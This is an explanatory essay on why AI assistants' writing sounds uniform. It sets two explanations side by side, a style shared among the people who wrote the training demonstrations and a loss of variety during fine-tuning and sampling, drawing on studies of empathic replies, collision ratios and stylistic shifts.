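# Why AI assistants can sound uniform even when their outputs vary: shared style and lost variety

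## What does it mean to say that assistants sound the same?

People who read a lot of text from AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often complain that it all sounds alike. In Scientific American's *Each AI Chatbot Has Its Own Distinctive Writing Style*, a linguist recalls comparing essays by ChatGPT with essays by people and noticing that ChatGPT's were in "a single voice". In Axios's *AI is changing how we write and speak*, Alex Mahadevan, who teaches journalists about AI, calls the prose grammatical but "soulless". By 2026 the voice had a nickname, "Claude speak", and Mint's *Now we’re all starting to talk like AI chatbots too* describes a San Francisco startup whose staff get a mark on a whiteboard for using words like "load-bearing" and "genuinely".

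People who complain that assistants sound the same usually say that training has narrowed what the models can write. Whether they are right depends largely on what "the same" means.

Suppose that in one week a user asks an assistant how to descale a kettle, whether to refinance a mortgage, why the First World War began, what to write to a bereaved colleague and what to cook with leftover rice. The five answers have no facts in common, but they follow a familiar pattern. Each opens with a friendly sentence that restates the question, lists four or five points with bold labels, and closes with an offer of more help, all in the same warm and slightly formal tone.

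Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) documented a real case of this kind in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*. They gave three models from about 2024 a set of 101 Reddit posts by people seeking support, and hired people with a psychology background to answer the same posts. Annotators labelled each phrase of each reply with one of ten "tactics", such as validating a feeling, paraphrasing the post or giving advice, and the researchers searched the resulting sequences for patterns. One pattern was an optional expression of sympathy, then paraphrase and validation in either order, then advice and information, then a few more rounds of reassurance and advice. It fitted 83% to 90% of the AI replies, depending on the model, and 40% of the human ones.

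### How developers make an assistant, and how it produces an answer

Developers start with a base model, which they train only to predict text. Given the start of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It can continue a recipe, a forum argument or a sonnet, each in its own style. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) describes the model as a tree that contains every possible text, with a probability on each branch. The helpful character that users chat with corresponds to only some of the paths through this tree.

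The next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), makes those paths likely. Developers collect demonstrations, which are example answers written by people or another model (the demonstrators), and train the base model to predict them token by token. In preference optimisation, which follows, human raters or a reward model that stands in for them pick the better of several answers, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) are two ways to do this. Some developers add a round of training on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics.

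The example answers used to fine-tune a model strongly affect its style. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues fine-tuned two base models from different companies on the same collection of ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two models' answers apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. When they instead fine-tuned two copies of one base model, each on a different assistant's answers, the classifier told the resulting models apart 98.9% of the time.

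A finished model still holds no fixed answer to a question. It holds probabilities, and a program has to draw an answer from them, which is what sampling means. The program picks one token at random according to the odds, adds it to the text, asks the model for new odds and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

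Each token changes the probabilities of the tokens after it, so a change of one word near the start can lead to two very different answers to the same prompt.

The sampling program's settings also affect how much an assistant's answers vary. Suppose a model gives "Certainly" a probability of 0.6 as its first word, "Sure" 0.3 and "Yes" 0.1. At a temperature of 1, the program picks the word using those probabilities. A temperature of 0.5 squares each number and rescales, which gives about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Another common setting, top-p, keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them in order until their probabilities reach a chosen total. With top-p at 0.9, "Yes" would never be the first word. So a company can make its assistant's answers more alike without further training.

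But these settings probably do not create the recognisable voice. Sun and colleagues tried to train a classifier to tell which of four sampling methods had produced a text from one small Llama model, and its accuracy did not exceed about 60% for any pair of methods. The classifier judged one text at a time, whereas the effect of a low temperature shows mainly when someone compares many answers to the same prompt.

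### Four comparisons

People who say that assistants sound the same are comparing texts, and there are at least four ways to choose them.

Someone who says assistants sound the same may have compared the parts of a single answer. Gueorguieva and colleagues print an assistant's full reply to a person who flew into rages over a video game. The middle of the reply is a list of six numbered suggestions, each starting with a bold label of two or three words, followed by a colon and an instruction. A reader could find that monotonous without having seen any other answer.

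Or they may have compared repeated answers to one prompt. According to TWiT.tv's *Here's Why AI Sounds So Generic* (2026), Mikah Sargent did this for a technology show, asking GPT-6 in five fresh chats for a short text to cancel dinner with a friend named Sam. All five replies contained an apology, none contained a reason, and two matched word for word. A model's per-sample variety is how much its outputs differ under repeated sampling. It can be very low for a short text message and much higher elsewhere. When AlgorithmWatch compared lists of 100 historical events, two lists from ChatGPT had on average only 18 events in common. Low variety is not always a fault. When Sargent asked for the capital of Australia five times, he got Canberra each time. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) base their whole method on this point in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*. For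 each kind of task, they ask whether a user would see two answers as meaningfully different and whether anyone would want them to be.

Ordinary users rarely make this comparison, because they read one answer to their question and move on. A teacher marking thirty essays on one topic and a recruiter reading a pile of cover letters for one job are exceptions.

Ordinary users usually see answers to different prompts, as in the case of the kettle and the mortgage. They can easily notice habits that recur across these answers, but they can't tell how varied the answers to any one prompt would have been. A user who got one reply about the kettle doesn't know whether the next forty would have been near copies or quite different replies with the same friendly opening.

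The last comparison is between different models, which is what "AI assistants all sound the same" literally refers to. Different models seem to be more alike in substance than in style. The Hechinger Report describes an experiment in which researchers put 100 open-ended questions to some 70 models, 50 times each, and often could not distinguish one company's answers from another's. Yet Sun and colleagues' classifier, given a text from one of five leading assistants of 2024, identified the right assistant 97.1% of the time, and about half the time from the first token alone. A person who complains about the voice of AI assistants but uses only one has not made this comparison either.

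### Style and content, average and spread

Content is what a text tells the reader, such as facts, advice or a plot. Style is how the text tells it, including its register, layout, word choice and opening. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked eight annotators to rate how similar pairs of answers were, first overall and then separately for meaning and for form. Meaning contributed more to the overall ratings, but form also contributed independently. Both answers in each pair responded to the same prompt. When the prompts differ, the content differs too, so any similarity a reader notices is mostly in the style.

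Either content or style can be uniform while the other varies. Jain and colleagues asked three assistants for a metaphor involving time, and by default the assistants kept producing the same content, a river, in different words. The replies to the Reddit posts each dealt with a different problem, but they all made the same moves in the same order.

The two are not perfectly separate. A habit of validating a feeling before giving advice could count as either, but here it counts as style because it persists when the subject changes. Sun and colleagues also found that assistants remain recognisable after their answers are reworded. A classifier could still name the source 91% of the time after another model had paraphrased the answers, and 58% of the time from one-paragraph summaries, compared with 20% for guessing. So an assistant is recognisable partly by what it includes and how much detail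 it gives.

A second distinction, between the average of a measurable style habit across a set of texts and the spread around that average, matters more for the diagnosis. The table below shows the number of bold phrases in each answer for four invented sets of five answers. The standard deviation measures how far the answers typically lie from their average.

| Set of answers | Bold phrases in each answer | Average | Standard deviation |
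|---|---|---|---|
| Light and varied | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Light and uniform | 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Heavy and varied | 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 | 10 | 1.4 |
| Heavy and uniform | 9, 10, 10, 10, 11 | 10 | 0.6 |

The two light sets differ in spread but not in average, and the two varied sets differ in average but not in spread. A reader used to light and varied prose would notice the bold type in both heavy sets at once and might well call both uniform, although the heavy and varied set varies exactly as much as the prose the reader is used to. Nobody could tell from a single answer with ten bold phrases which heavy set it came from.

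Real measurements often cover only one of the two quantities. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study by the marketing firm Graphite, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses em dashes 88% less often than people did before ChatGPT. It also reports that statements about what things are not appear 12 times as often in Astra's writing as in human writing. Both figures compare averages, and they would be the same whether Astra's answers varied widely around their average or hardly at all.

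In a second study, on 1,000 Reddit posts, Gueorguieva and colleagues found that human replies varied much more in length than those of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of 2024. The human replies averaged 183 words and the model's averaged 179, but the standard deviation was 98.8 words for the people and 8.0 for the model. Part of this gap comes from the instructions, because the researchers gave the models a word limit and the people had none.

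The same study shows that how uniform the models look depends on which people they are compared with. On these new posts, the template fitted 60% to 83% of the replies from three newer models and 6% of the human replies. The human figure had been 40% in the first study. It fell because the humans were now Reddit users writing voluntarily, who talked about their own lives far more than the hired writers had. The models look moderately more uniform than the hired writers and vastly more uniform than the Reddit users, which supports Rios-Sialer's argument that diversity has meaning only against a stated context.

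### The puzzle

SFT is maximum-likelihood training, which adjusts the model to make the demonstrations as probable as possible. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so the penalty grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. If one demonstrator in a hundred writes in clipped fragments, a model that gave such fragments almost no probability would incur a very large penalty on that person's answers. Maximum-likelihood training therefore tends to give some probability to every kind of text in its data, which is known as mode covering. A model that fitted its demonstrations well would behave roughly as if it picked one of its writers at random and wrote as that person would, but people report hearing the same voice each time.

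Uniformity is easy to explain when the demonstrations all came from another assistant, because there was only one voice to copy. It is harder to explain when many people wrote them. Preference optimisation may account for much of the effect, since it has no penalty comparable to SFT's for dropping a style that raters like a little less, but this does not fit all of the evidence. Qiu and colleagues followed two openly documented models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, through their stages of training. They found that each model's habits of opening, closing and using headings emerged during SFT, the stage that should preserve the different styles in the demonstrations. Preference optimisation then strengthened some of these habits and weakened others.

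One explanation is that the demonstrators shared a style. They may have differed from one another, but they were all answering strangers' questions politely, in tidy paragraphs, perhaps under the same written guidelines. A model that copied each of them faithfully would repeat these shared habits in nearly every answer, and a reader would hear the habits as a voice. In the table, this is a move from light and varied to heavy and varied.

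The other explanation, and the usual one, is distributional narrowing, which means that a model's outputs vary less than a stated reference, either the demonstrations or the base model's outputs. This can happen whether or not the average output changes.

Shared style and lost variety can occur together. A model can pick up habits that its demonstrators shared and also lose some of the differences between them, which would put it in the "heavy and uniform" row. If a developer then restored all of the lost variety, every answer would still contain at least eight bold phrases.

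## What would a model produce if it copied its human writers faithfully?

Suppose two people write all of an assistant's demonstrations. Writer A answers every question in about 100 words, and writer B takes about 300. A model that copied them faithfully would produce short and long answers in proportion to how many each person wrote. It would hardly ever produce a 200-word answer, because neither of them writes one.

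Such a model is a mixture of writers: to sample from it is to draw a writer first and then a text by that writer. In symbols:

p(y | x) = Σ_w p(w | x) × p(y | x, w)

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer and w is a writer. The writer's weight, p(w | x), is the chance that an answer to this prompt comes from w, and p(y | x, w) is the chance that w would answer with exactly y.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) applies this formula to chess players, weighting each player equally. The paper points out that the mixture itself is the model with the lowest possible cross-entropy, the average penalty that SFT minimises. This argument assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit any distribution, and no real model has either.

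### Why training penalises leaving a writer out

The cross-entropy of a model splits into two parts:

cross-entropy = entropy of the demonstrators' answers + KL(data ‖ model)

The entropy is the unpredictability that would remain even for a perfect model, and training cannot change it. All that training can reduce is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which measures how far the model's probabilities q are from the demonstrators' probabilities p:

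KL(data ‖ model) = Σ_y p(y | x) × log [ p(y | x) / q(y | x) ]

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Each term is weighted by how often the demonstrators write y, so the model is penalized for giving too little probability to what they write. This pushes it to cover the full range of their writing, which is known as mode covering. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, even define a model's diversity by its cross-entropy on human text, since a model can score well only by covering what people write.

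The penalty for missing a writer is finite, though, because language models never give a text a probability of exactly zero. Suppose one demonstrator in a hundred writes in clipped fragments and nobody else writes anything similar. A model that gave this person's answers a total probability of one in a million, and copied everyone else correctly, would have a KL of about 0.08 nats per answer (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). That penalty is small enough that a rare writer could fade in practice. If training minimised the divergence in the other direction, KL(model ‖ data), the penalty for dropping the writer altogether would be only 0.01 nats.

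### How a sample settles on one writer

A sample from a faithful copy would still end up reading as if one person wrote it, even though a language model has no separate step for choosing a writer. Each token makes some writers more likely than others to have produced the text so far, and this shifts the probabilities for the next token.

Let A have a weight of 0.6 and B a weight of 0.4. A opens 90% of answers with "Sure", and B opens 10% that way. The probability that an answer opens with "Sure" is then

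0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

A accounts for 0.54 of that 0.58. Once "Sure" is in the text, A's weight is 0.54 / 0.58, or 0.93, so the probabilities for the next token are almost entirely A's. If the answer had opened differently, B's weight would have risen from 0.4 to 0.86.

The same calculation is easier in odds. Before the first token, the odds on A are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. "Sure" is nine times as likely from A as from B, so it multiplies the odds by nine, to 13.5. Suppose also that 80% of A's answers and 20% of B's are lists, whatever the opening. A list would then multiply the odds by another four, to 54, which is a weight of 0.98 on A. A word that both writers use equally often leaves the odds unchanged.

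A model that blended A and B at every choice, with the weights fixed at 0.6 and 0.4, would sound like an average of its writers, which is how people sometimes imagine an assistant's voice. The table compares such a model with the mixture.

| Answer | Faithful mixture | Writers blended at every choice |
|---|---|---|
| "Sure", then a list (typical of A) | 44% | 32% |
| "Sure", no list | 14% | 26% |
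| Another opening, then a list | 12% | 24% |
| Another opening, no list (typical of B) | 30% | 18% |

The blended model pairs one writer's usual opening with the other's usual layout in half of its answers. The mixture does so in 26% of its answers, the same rate as writer A alone and writer B alone.

A model can copy its writers faithfully even if the demonstrations aren't labeled with their names. To predict the rest of an answer well, its probabilities must depend on the style of the beginning. The same is true of base models, which people often describe as mixtures of personas.

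### How the sampling settings can undo the mixture

These figures hold for sampling at a temperature of 1. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, would open every answer with "Sure" and continue in writer A's style. Writer B's style would never appear, even though B wrote 40% of the demonstrations.

A temperature of 0.5 has a milder effect. It raises the probability of "Sure" from 0.58 to about 0.66 if all the other openings count as one token. If they were two tokens with a probability of 0.21 each, "Sure" would reach 0.79, because squaring shrinks smaller probabilities by a larger factor. When the same temperature also acts on the choice of layout in the two-way example, the combination typical of A rises from 44% to 60% of answers, the one typical of B stays at 30%, and answers that mix the two writers' habits fall from 26% to 11%. So a moderately low temperature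 can make each writer's untypical answers rarer while keeping both writers' typical ones.

Zhang and colleagues trained small models on online chess games, limiting each model's data to players below a certain rating. At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at about 1,500. Zhang and colleagues explain this as a majority vote. Weak players make different mistakes, and the most popular move is often a good one, so the vote removes blunders. A similar vote in prose would remove whatever is peculiar to one writer, good or bad, and leave the most conventional choice at each step.

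### Does fine-tuning reach the mixture?

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested whether SFT brings a model's variety to the level of the people it copies. Their measure is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt coincide, which they call collision:

C(p) = Σ_a p(a)²

The collision ratio R is the model's collision divided by the people's. A ratio of 1 means equal variety, and a ratio of 2 means that the model has half as many effective choices. A ratio below 1 means that the model is more varied than the people, which is called over-dispersion. In the example of A and B, two answers agree on whether to open with "Sure" 51% of the time. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 would give a ratio of 1.07, and greedy decoding would give 1.95. Long texts almost never match exactly, so Skobelev and colleagues replace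 the match with a similarity score between 0 and 1.

They then ask which way a limited sample of demonstrations pushes the ratio. Imagine training the same model many times, each time on a fresh sample of answers by the same people. Let b be the difference between the models' average probabilities and the people's true ones. The expected ratio is

E[R] = 1 + (variance + squared bias + 2 Σ_a p(a) b(a)) / C(p)

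Variance, which is how much the fitted probabilities differ from one training run to another, makes models repetitive. Suppose three answers are equally popular, but a sample of six people splits 4, 1 and 1. A model that reproduced this split would have a collision (the chance that two of its answers match) of 0.5, when the true value is 0.33. Another six people might favour a different answer, but a model trained on them would usually be too concentrated as well.

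Squared bias also pushes the ratio up. The last term can be positive or negative. It is negative when the models give too little probability to the answers that people favour, which they tend to do if their starting probabilities were very spread out. It can then outweigh the other terms, so a shortage of data doesn't always make a model too uniform.

Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on the size of the error:

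| C(model) − C(people) | ≤ √KL(people ‖ model)

The proof uses pairs of answers, which have twice the KL of a single answer. Pinsker's inequality limits how much the probability of any event, such as a match, can differ between the model and its demonstrators to the square root of half the pair's KL. If the KL for a single answer is 0.01 nats, the two collision probabilities can differ by at most 0.1. Since SFT trains the model to reduce this same KL, a model that came close enough to the minimum could not be much more or less repetitive than its demonstrators.

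#### The three experiments

The first experiment used two invented languages with known probabilities. For each language, the researchers trained 10,000 small models, 100 at each of 100 sample sizes. In one language, the models started from random weights and produced too much variety at the smallest sample size and too little at most of the others. In the other, the models started out biased toward a few common tokens, and their average ratio at the smallest sample size was about 4.5. In both languages, the models' variety approached the true level as the data grew.

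The second experiment used real answers from three opinion surveys: the General Social Survey, the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies. The researchers tested four instruction-tuned models with at most about 4 billion parameters. They described a respondent to the model by traits such as age, sex, region and education, and asked it to choose one of the listed answers. They compared the model's probabilities for those answers with the answers of at least 60 respondents who fitted the same description.

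The third used CodeNet, a collection of people's solutions to programming problems. The researchers measured similarity by the number of edits needed to turn one program's structure into another's. The table gives the median collision ratios on the General Social Survey and CodeNet.

| Model | Survey, before | Survey, highest at any sample size | Survey, all data | Code, before | Code, all data |
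|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-2b-it | 2.11 | 1.95 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.99 | 2.22 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.61 | 1.18 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| gemma-3-4b-it | 2.28 | 2.19 | 1.01 | 1.64 | 0.97 |

Three of the four models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 across all three surveys. After training on roughly 3,000 examples, every model was within 10% of 1 on every survey. The models mostly got there by matching people's answers more closely, rather than by spreading probability over the wrong answers. The median share of probability that would have to move for a model to match the people fell from between 0.32 and 0.76, depending on the model and survey, to between 0.06 and 0.11. The ratios were still 1.01 to 1.05 when the models were compared with respondents whose answers had been held out of training.

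The code results point the same way but are weaker. All four medians moved closer to 1, though gemma-2-2b-it's was already very close. Only valid Python programs counted, and just 13.5% of Qwen3.5-4B's programs were valid before fine-tuning. The models also ran with different default settings, so differences between them mean little.

### How far this reaches into prose

Survey answers and contest programs are very different from an assistant's prose. A survey answer is one choice from a short list, and survey data contain many answers to the same question from similar people. The demonstrations used to train an assistant often include only one answer to each prompt.

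The mathematical guarantee also weakens as answers get longer, because the KL of an answer adds up over its tokens. Two collision probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the bound rules nothing out once the KL reaches 1 nat. A 300-token answer with an excess of only 0.01 nats per token has a KL of 3 nats. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 at that length, the excess must be about 0.00003 nats per token. Skobelev and colleagues say that the bound is not informative for their programs, so the improvement observed on CodeNet does not follow from the theorem.

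Cao and colleagues studied actual prose, although they mainly used base models. They had models from four families continue Wikipedia passages and short stories, then compared the unpredictability of the models' text with the models' cross-entropy on the human text. If a model copied human writing perfectly, the two would be equal. Instead, the unpredictability of the models' text was higher, and the gap grew as the text went on.

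This happens because a model trains on human text but continues its own text when it generates. Any odd token it produces becomes part of the context for the next one, so small errors accumulate. Larger models did little better on prose. At the rate of improvement that Cao and colleagues measured, cutting the error tenfold could take 10 billion times as much data.

A base model sampled at a temperature of 1 tends to produce text that is too varied and sometimes incoherent. This is largely why developers use lower temperatures and exclude unlikely tokens, which improves the text but makes it less diverse. Instruction tuning has a similar effect, and it made the text too predictable in the largest models that Cao and colleagues tested.

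### The case that fine-tuning loses variety

Other researchers hold that ordinary cross-entropy fine-tuning inherently reduces variety. In *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) start from a single training step. Suppose the model gives four possible next tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the third is the one that comes next in the demonstration. The step raises the third token's score in proportion to 0.8 and lowers the other tokens' scores in proportion to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1.

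Training on a demonstration makes every alternative less likely, however sensible it is. If the demonstration says "I like coffee", then "tea" becomes less likely. If training continues on this one example, the probability of "coffee" keeps rising until no other token has any. Chen, Liu and Meng (2026) make the same argument about mathematics in *SED-SFT*, saying that cross-entropy drives a model towards a "single correct path".

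This is correct for one example, but the outcome changes when many demonstrations share a context. Suppose 58 of 100 answers open with "Sure", and let f be the probability the model assigns to that opening. Those 58 answers raise the score of "Sure" in proportion to 58 × (1 − f), and the other 42 lower it in proportion to 42 × f. The two effects balance when f is 0.58, the same share as in the demonstrations.

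So a great deal depends on how often a context recurs in the data. For a simple model that only keeps a table of counts, Skobelev and colleagues work out the expected collision ratio exactly:

E[R] = 1 + (N − 1) / n

Here N is the effective number of ways people continue a given context, and n is the number of times that context appears in the data. With 100 continuations and 1,000 examples, the ratio is 1.10. With only one example, it is 100, which means the model can only repeat that example. A few dozen words into a prose answer, almost every context is unique, so a table of counts would reproduce the demonstrations word for word. A neural network can do better because it also learns from similar contexts, but no formula this simple gives the size of the improvement.

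Li and colleagues agree about the ideal case. In an appendix, they note that cross-entropy on the full population of answers amounts to matching its distribution, and they blame the loss of variety on the limited data available for SFT. Skobelev and colleagues' results include an example of this loss. Qwen3.5-2B began with almost exactly human variety on the General Social Survey, and a small amount of fine-tuning more than doubled its collision ratio before further data brought it back. The two views are compatible and mostly concern different amounts of data per context.

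The direct evidence for a loss of variety is weaker than the argument for one. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a base model, Llama-3.1-8B, on about 61,000 answers written by other models. Compared with the base model, the fine-tuned model scored lower on two measures of diversity, falling from 73.6 to 71.1 on one and from 14.2 to 13.9 on the other. Both drops are small, and a model that copied its training answers perfectly would also show a drop if those answers were less varied than the base model's.

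Chen and colleagues trained already instruction-tuned models on 20,000 mathematics examples. Answers overlapped less with their method (a score of 35.6) than with ordinary fine-tuning (43.1). This shows that a different training objective can produce more variety, but it doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning produced less variety than the demonstrations contained.

Both groups propose remedies that don't copy the human writers faithfully. Li and colleagues' method, GEM, trains the model toward a flatter version of people's probabilities, made by raising them to a power below 1 and rescaling. At the setting they used, 0.7, the probability of "Sure" would be 0.56 instead of 0.58 even with unlimited data. SED-SFT adds a penalty that is smallest when the demonstrated token has a probability of 0.5, whatever share of people would have used it, and applies it only where the model is fairly uncertain.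 Chen and colleagues want the extra variety because it gives later reinforcement learning more to explore, and for that purpose it doesn't matter much whether the variety matches the demonstrators' own.

The shortage of data may be less severe for stylistic habits than these arguments suggest. Every demonstration has an opening, a length and a layout, so 60,000 answers contain 60,000 examples of how to open an answer, even if no two prompts are alike. A fine-tuned model probably learns the spread of these habits much better than the spread of answers people might give to any one question. This would fit a finding in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) that variety of meaning fell during post-training while variety of wording held steady or rose.

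## How could text from many different writers still sound like one voice?

Hotel managers' replies to online reviews sound much alike, although thousands of people write them. Most thank the guest for the feedback, regret that the stay fell short, promise to speak to the team and hope for another visit. A colleague might recognise a manager's personal habits, but someone who reads twenty replies while choosing a hotel hears one voice, because the replies share the features that distinguish them from ordinary prose.

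A model that copied many demonstrators faithfully could sound like one writer for the same reason. The argument needs three premises:

1. The demonstrators share a large departure from the reader's norm, which is the ordinary prose against which a reader notices that a text is unusual.
2. The differences between demonstrators are small, or too faint to notice in a single text.
3. When readers judge whether texts sound alike, the shared departure counts for more than the spread around it.

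If all three premises hold, readers will hear one voice in a faithful mixture of writers, so an assistant could sound uniform even though its model has lost no variety. This doesn't show that any real assistant does, because each premise is a factual claim that could be false.

No published work appears to make the whole argument, so this section reconstructs it from several works, none of which tested what readers hear. The idea of a mixture of writers comes from Zhang and colleagues' work on chess. The idea that a shared situation gives many writers a shared style owes much to the linguist Douglas Biber, who showed in 1988 that features such as past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns rise and fall together from one kind of text to another. Mahapatra (2026) applied a similar idea to language models in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, arguing that prompts for explanations bring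 out the habits of explanatory documents. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) used the term "stylistic attractors" in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* for patterns toward which most models lean.

### A shared shift in numbers

Think of a text's style as a list of measurements, such as sentence length, bold phrases per answer and semicolons per thousand words. Each text is then a point in a space with one dimension per habit, and its position has four parts:

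style = reader's norm + s + w + e

Here s is the shift that all the demonstrators share, w is how one writer differs from the others, and e is how one text differs from the same writer's other texts. Both w and e average to zero, and they vary independently. The squared length of the shift is |s|², and the average squared lengths of w and e are σw² and σe². The spread of the texts around their own average is σw² + σe².

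A reader who notices departures from the norm is comparing one text's s + w + e with another's. One measure of how alike two departures are is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Texts by two different writers have only s in common, so their expected similarity is about

|s|² / (|s|² + σw² + σe²)

The formula is approximate because the average of a ratio is not exactly the ratio of the averages. It works well when the variation is spread over many habits.

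Suppose |s|² is 9 and σw² and σe² are both 1. Two texts by different writers then have a similarity of 9/11, or 0.82. Two texts by the same writer also share w, so their similarity is 10/11, or 0.91. Texts by different writers would therefore seem almost as alike as texts by the same writer.

If training removed every difference between the writers, so that the model always wrote like the average demonstrator, the spread would halve from 2 to 1, but the similarity would rise only from 0.82 to 0.90. A reader who hears a single voice can therefore barely tell which of the two models produced the text. The similarity would also reach 0.90 if the writers stayed as varied as before and the shared shift grew from 3 units to about 4.2.

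The table repeats the comparison for shifts of other sizes.

| Squared length of the shared shift | Similarity, faithful mixture | Similarity, no differences between writers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 25 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

A careful reader might be able to tell the models apart if the shift is modest, but both would sound like a single voice if it is very large. The top row describes a reader whose norm is the demonstrators' average style, perhaps because the reader is a demonstrator too. For that reader, two texts by the same writer in the faithful mixture would have a similarity of 0.5 and texts by different writers would have a similarity of 0, so individual voices would stand out.

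Using the cosine assumes the third premise, that readers judge mainly by the shared departure. If they judged by the distance between texts instead, s would cancel out. The average squared distance between texts by different writers is twice the spread, so it would fall from 4 to 2 when the model narrowed, and readers might well notice. The argument therefore depends on an empirical fact about how people read.

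The model also assumes that s is the same for every prompt, but real demonstrators might sound much more alike when they explain a tax rule than when they write a poem.

### Why the differences between writers are hard to hear

Readers can miss even a twofold difference between writers when the texts are short. If one writer uses 2 semicolons per 1,000 words and another uses 4, their 250-word answers will average half a semicolon and one semicolon, respectively.

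If semicolons turn up at random, the variance of a count equals its average. After 24 answers, or 6,000 words, from each writer, the expected totals are 12 and 24. The expected difference is 12 and its standard error is √(12 + 24), or 6, so the difference just reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance. Even then, a real comparison would pass the threshold only about half the time.

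With one answer from each writer, the writer who generally uses more semicolons would have more of them 47% of the time, the same number 35% of the time, and fewer 18% of the time.

Someone chatting with an assistant has a harder task, because the answers aren't labeled with the writer whose style they follow. If a model copied these two writers equally often, the only sign that there were two would be that the number of semicolons varied slightly more than it would with one writer. The variance would be 0.81 instead of 0.75, and establishing that difference at two standard errors would take more than a thousand answers.

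A habit that appears in 90% of answers is far easier to notice than a rare one. A reader of three answers would see it in at least two of them 97% of the time. If only one ordinary text in twenty had the habit, a reader would see it in at least two of three texts less than 1% of the time.

One objection is that writers differ in many habits at once, and the evidence from separate habits adds up. If two writers differed as much in each of 24 independent habits as they do in their use of semicolons, one answer from each would provide as much evidence as 24 answers from each do about semicolons alone. Researchers who identify anonymous authors rely on this when they count many common words together.

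Even so, they have often needed a lot of text. *Authorship identification under domain shift*, a survey, cites an experiment in which reliable attribution took about 5,000 words for English novels, and more than 60% of attributions were false at 1,000 words. *Short Samples in Authorship Attribution* lowered the requirement to less than 2,000 words, but only for texts with a clear authorial signal. *The Importance of Suppressing Domain Style in Authorship Analysis* (2020) gives 500 words as a commonly accepted minimum for measuring an author's style, twice the length of the answers in the semicolon example. Attribution can also be less accurate when there are more possible authors. The survey cites one method that was right about 80% of the time with two candidates and 11% with 145.

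Newer programs do much better on short texts. According to the same survey, systems that judge whether one person wrote two German texts scored about 0.78 at 25 words and nearly 1 at 900, on a scale where 1 is perfect. So a short answer can contain a lot of information about its writer. The second premise only requires that ordinary readers fail to notice it. Sun and colleagues' classifier identified assistants from single texts, but this is a poor guide to what people notice, because readers may miss differences that a classifier detects.

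### Do assistants share a large departure from ordinary prose?

Most companies keep their demonstrations private, so researchers have mainly looked for the shared departure in the models' output. That output is indirect evidence about the people who wrote the demonstrations, because a shift in a model's style could also come from preference optimisation or from a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company puts before a conversation.

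Milička and colleagues tested 16 models on contemporary British texts of many kinds. They gave each model the first 500 words of a text, asked for a continuation in the same style, and compared the result with the rest of the original. Following Biber, they combined 67 features into six dimensions of style. One runs from informal, interactive writing, called "involved", to informational writing, and another from narrative to non-narrative.

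Human style also drifts within a text, and the second halves of these texts were on average more informational than the first. The researchers therefore scaled each model's shift by the ordinary variation between human passages:

score = average difference between human and model continuations / standard error of the difference between the two human halves

Most models' texts differed from the originals in similar ways. They were more informational, less abstract, and more explicit about what they referred to, rather than leaving it to be understood from the situation. The models generally matched how narrative the originals were. In Czech, the models' texts also tended to shift in the same directions as one another, and the shifts were much larger than in English.

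The scores are easy to misread because a standard error shrinks as the number of texts grows. With 400 texts, a score of 20 would mean an average shift of one standard deviation. A high score therefore shows that a shift is unlikely to be due to chance, but not that a reader would notice it. The scores also compare averages, which may be why Milička and colleagues found no systematic effect of temperature.

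One of their comparisons comes close to isolating a shared shift in style. They ran GPT-3.5 Turbo with a short instruction to continue the text, and again with a long system prompt that had leaked from ChatGPT. The long prompt changed the model's style greatly and fairly evenly across different kinds of text, bringing it closer to the style of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to its own style under the short instruction. Other shifts were less even. Between the chat and completion versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, the differences on two dimensions were mostly in fiction, while news and academic writing differed little.

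*AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), a companion paper by the same researchers, concludes that each model has its own shifts and that there is no single "AI language". These individual differences are compatible with the common directions, just as hotel managers can differ from one another and still share a professional way of speaking.

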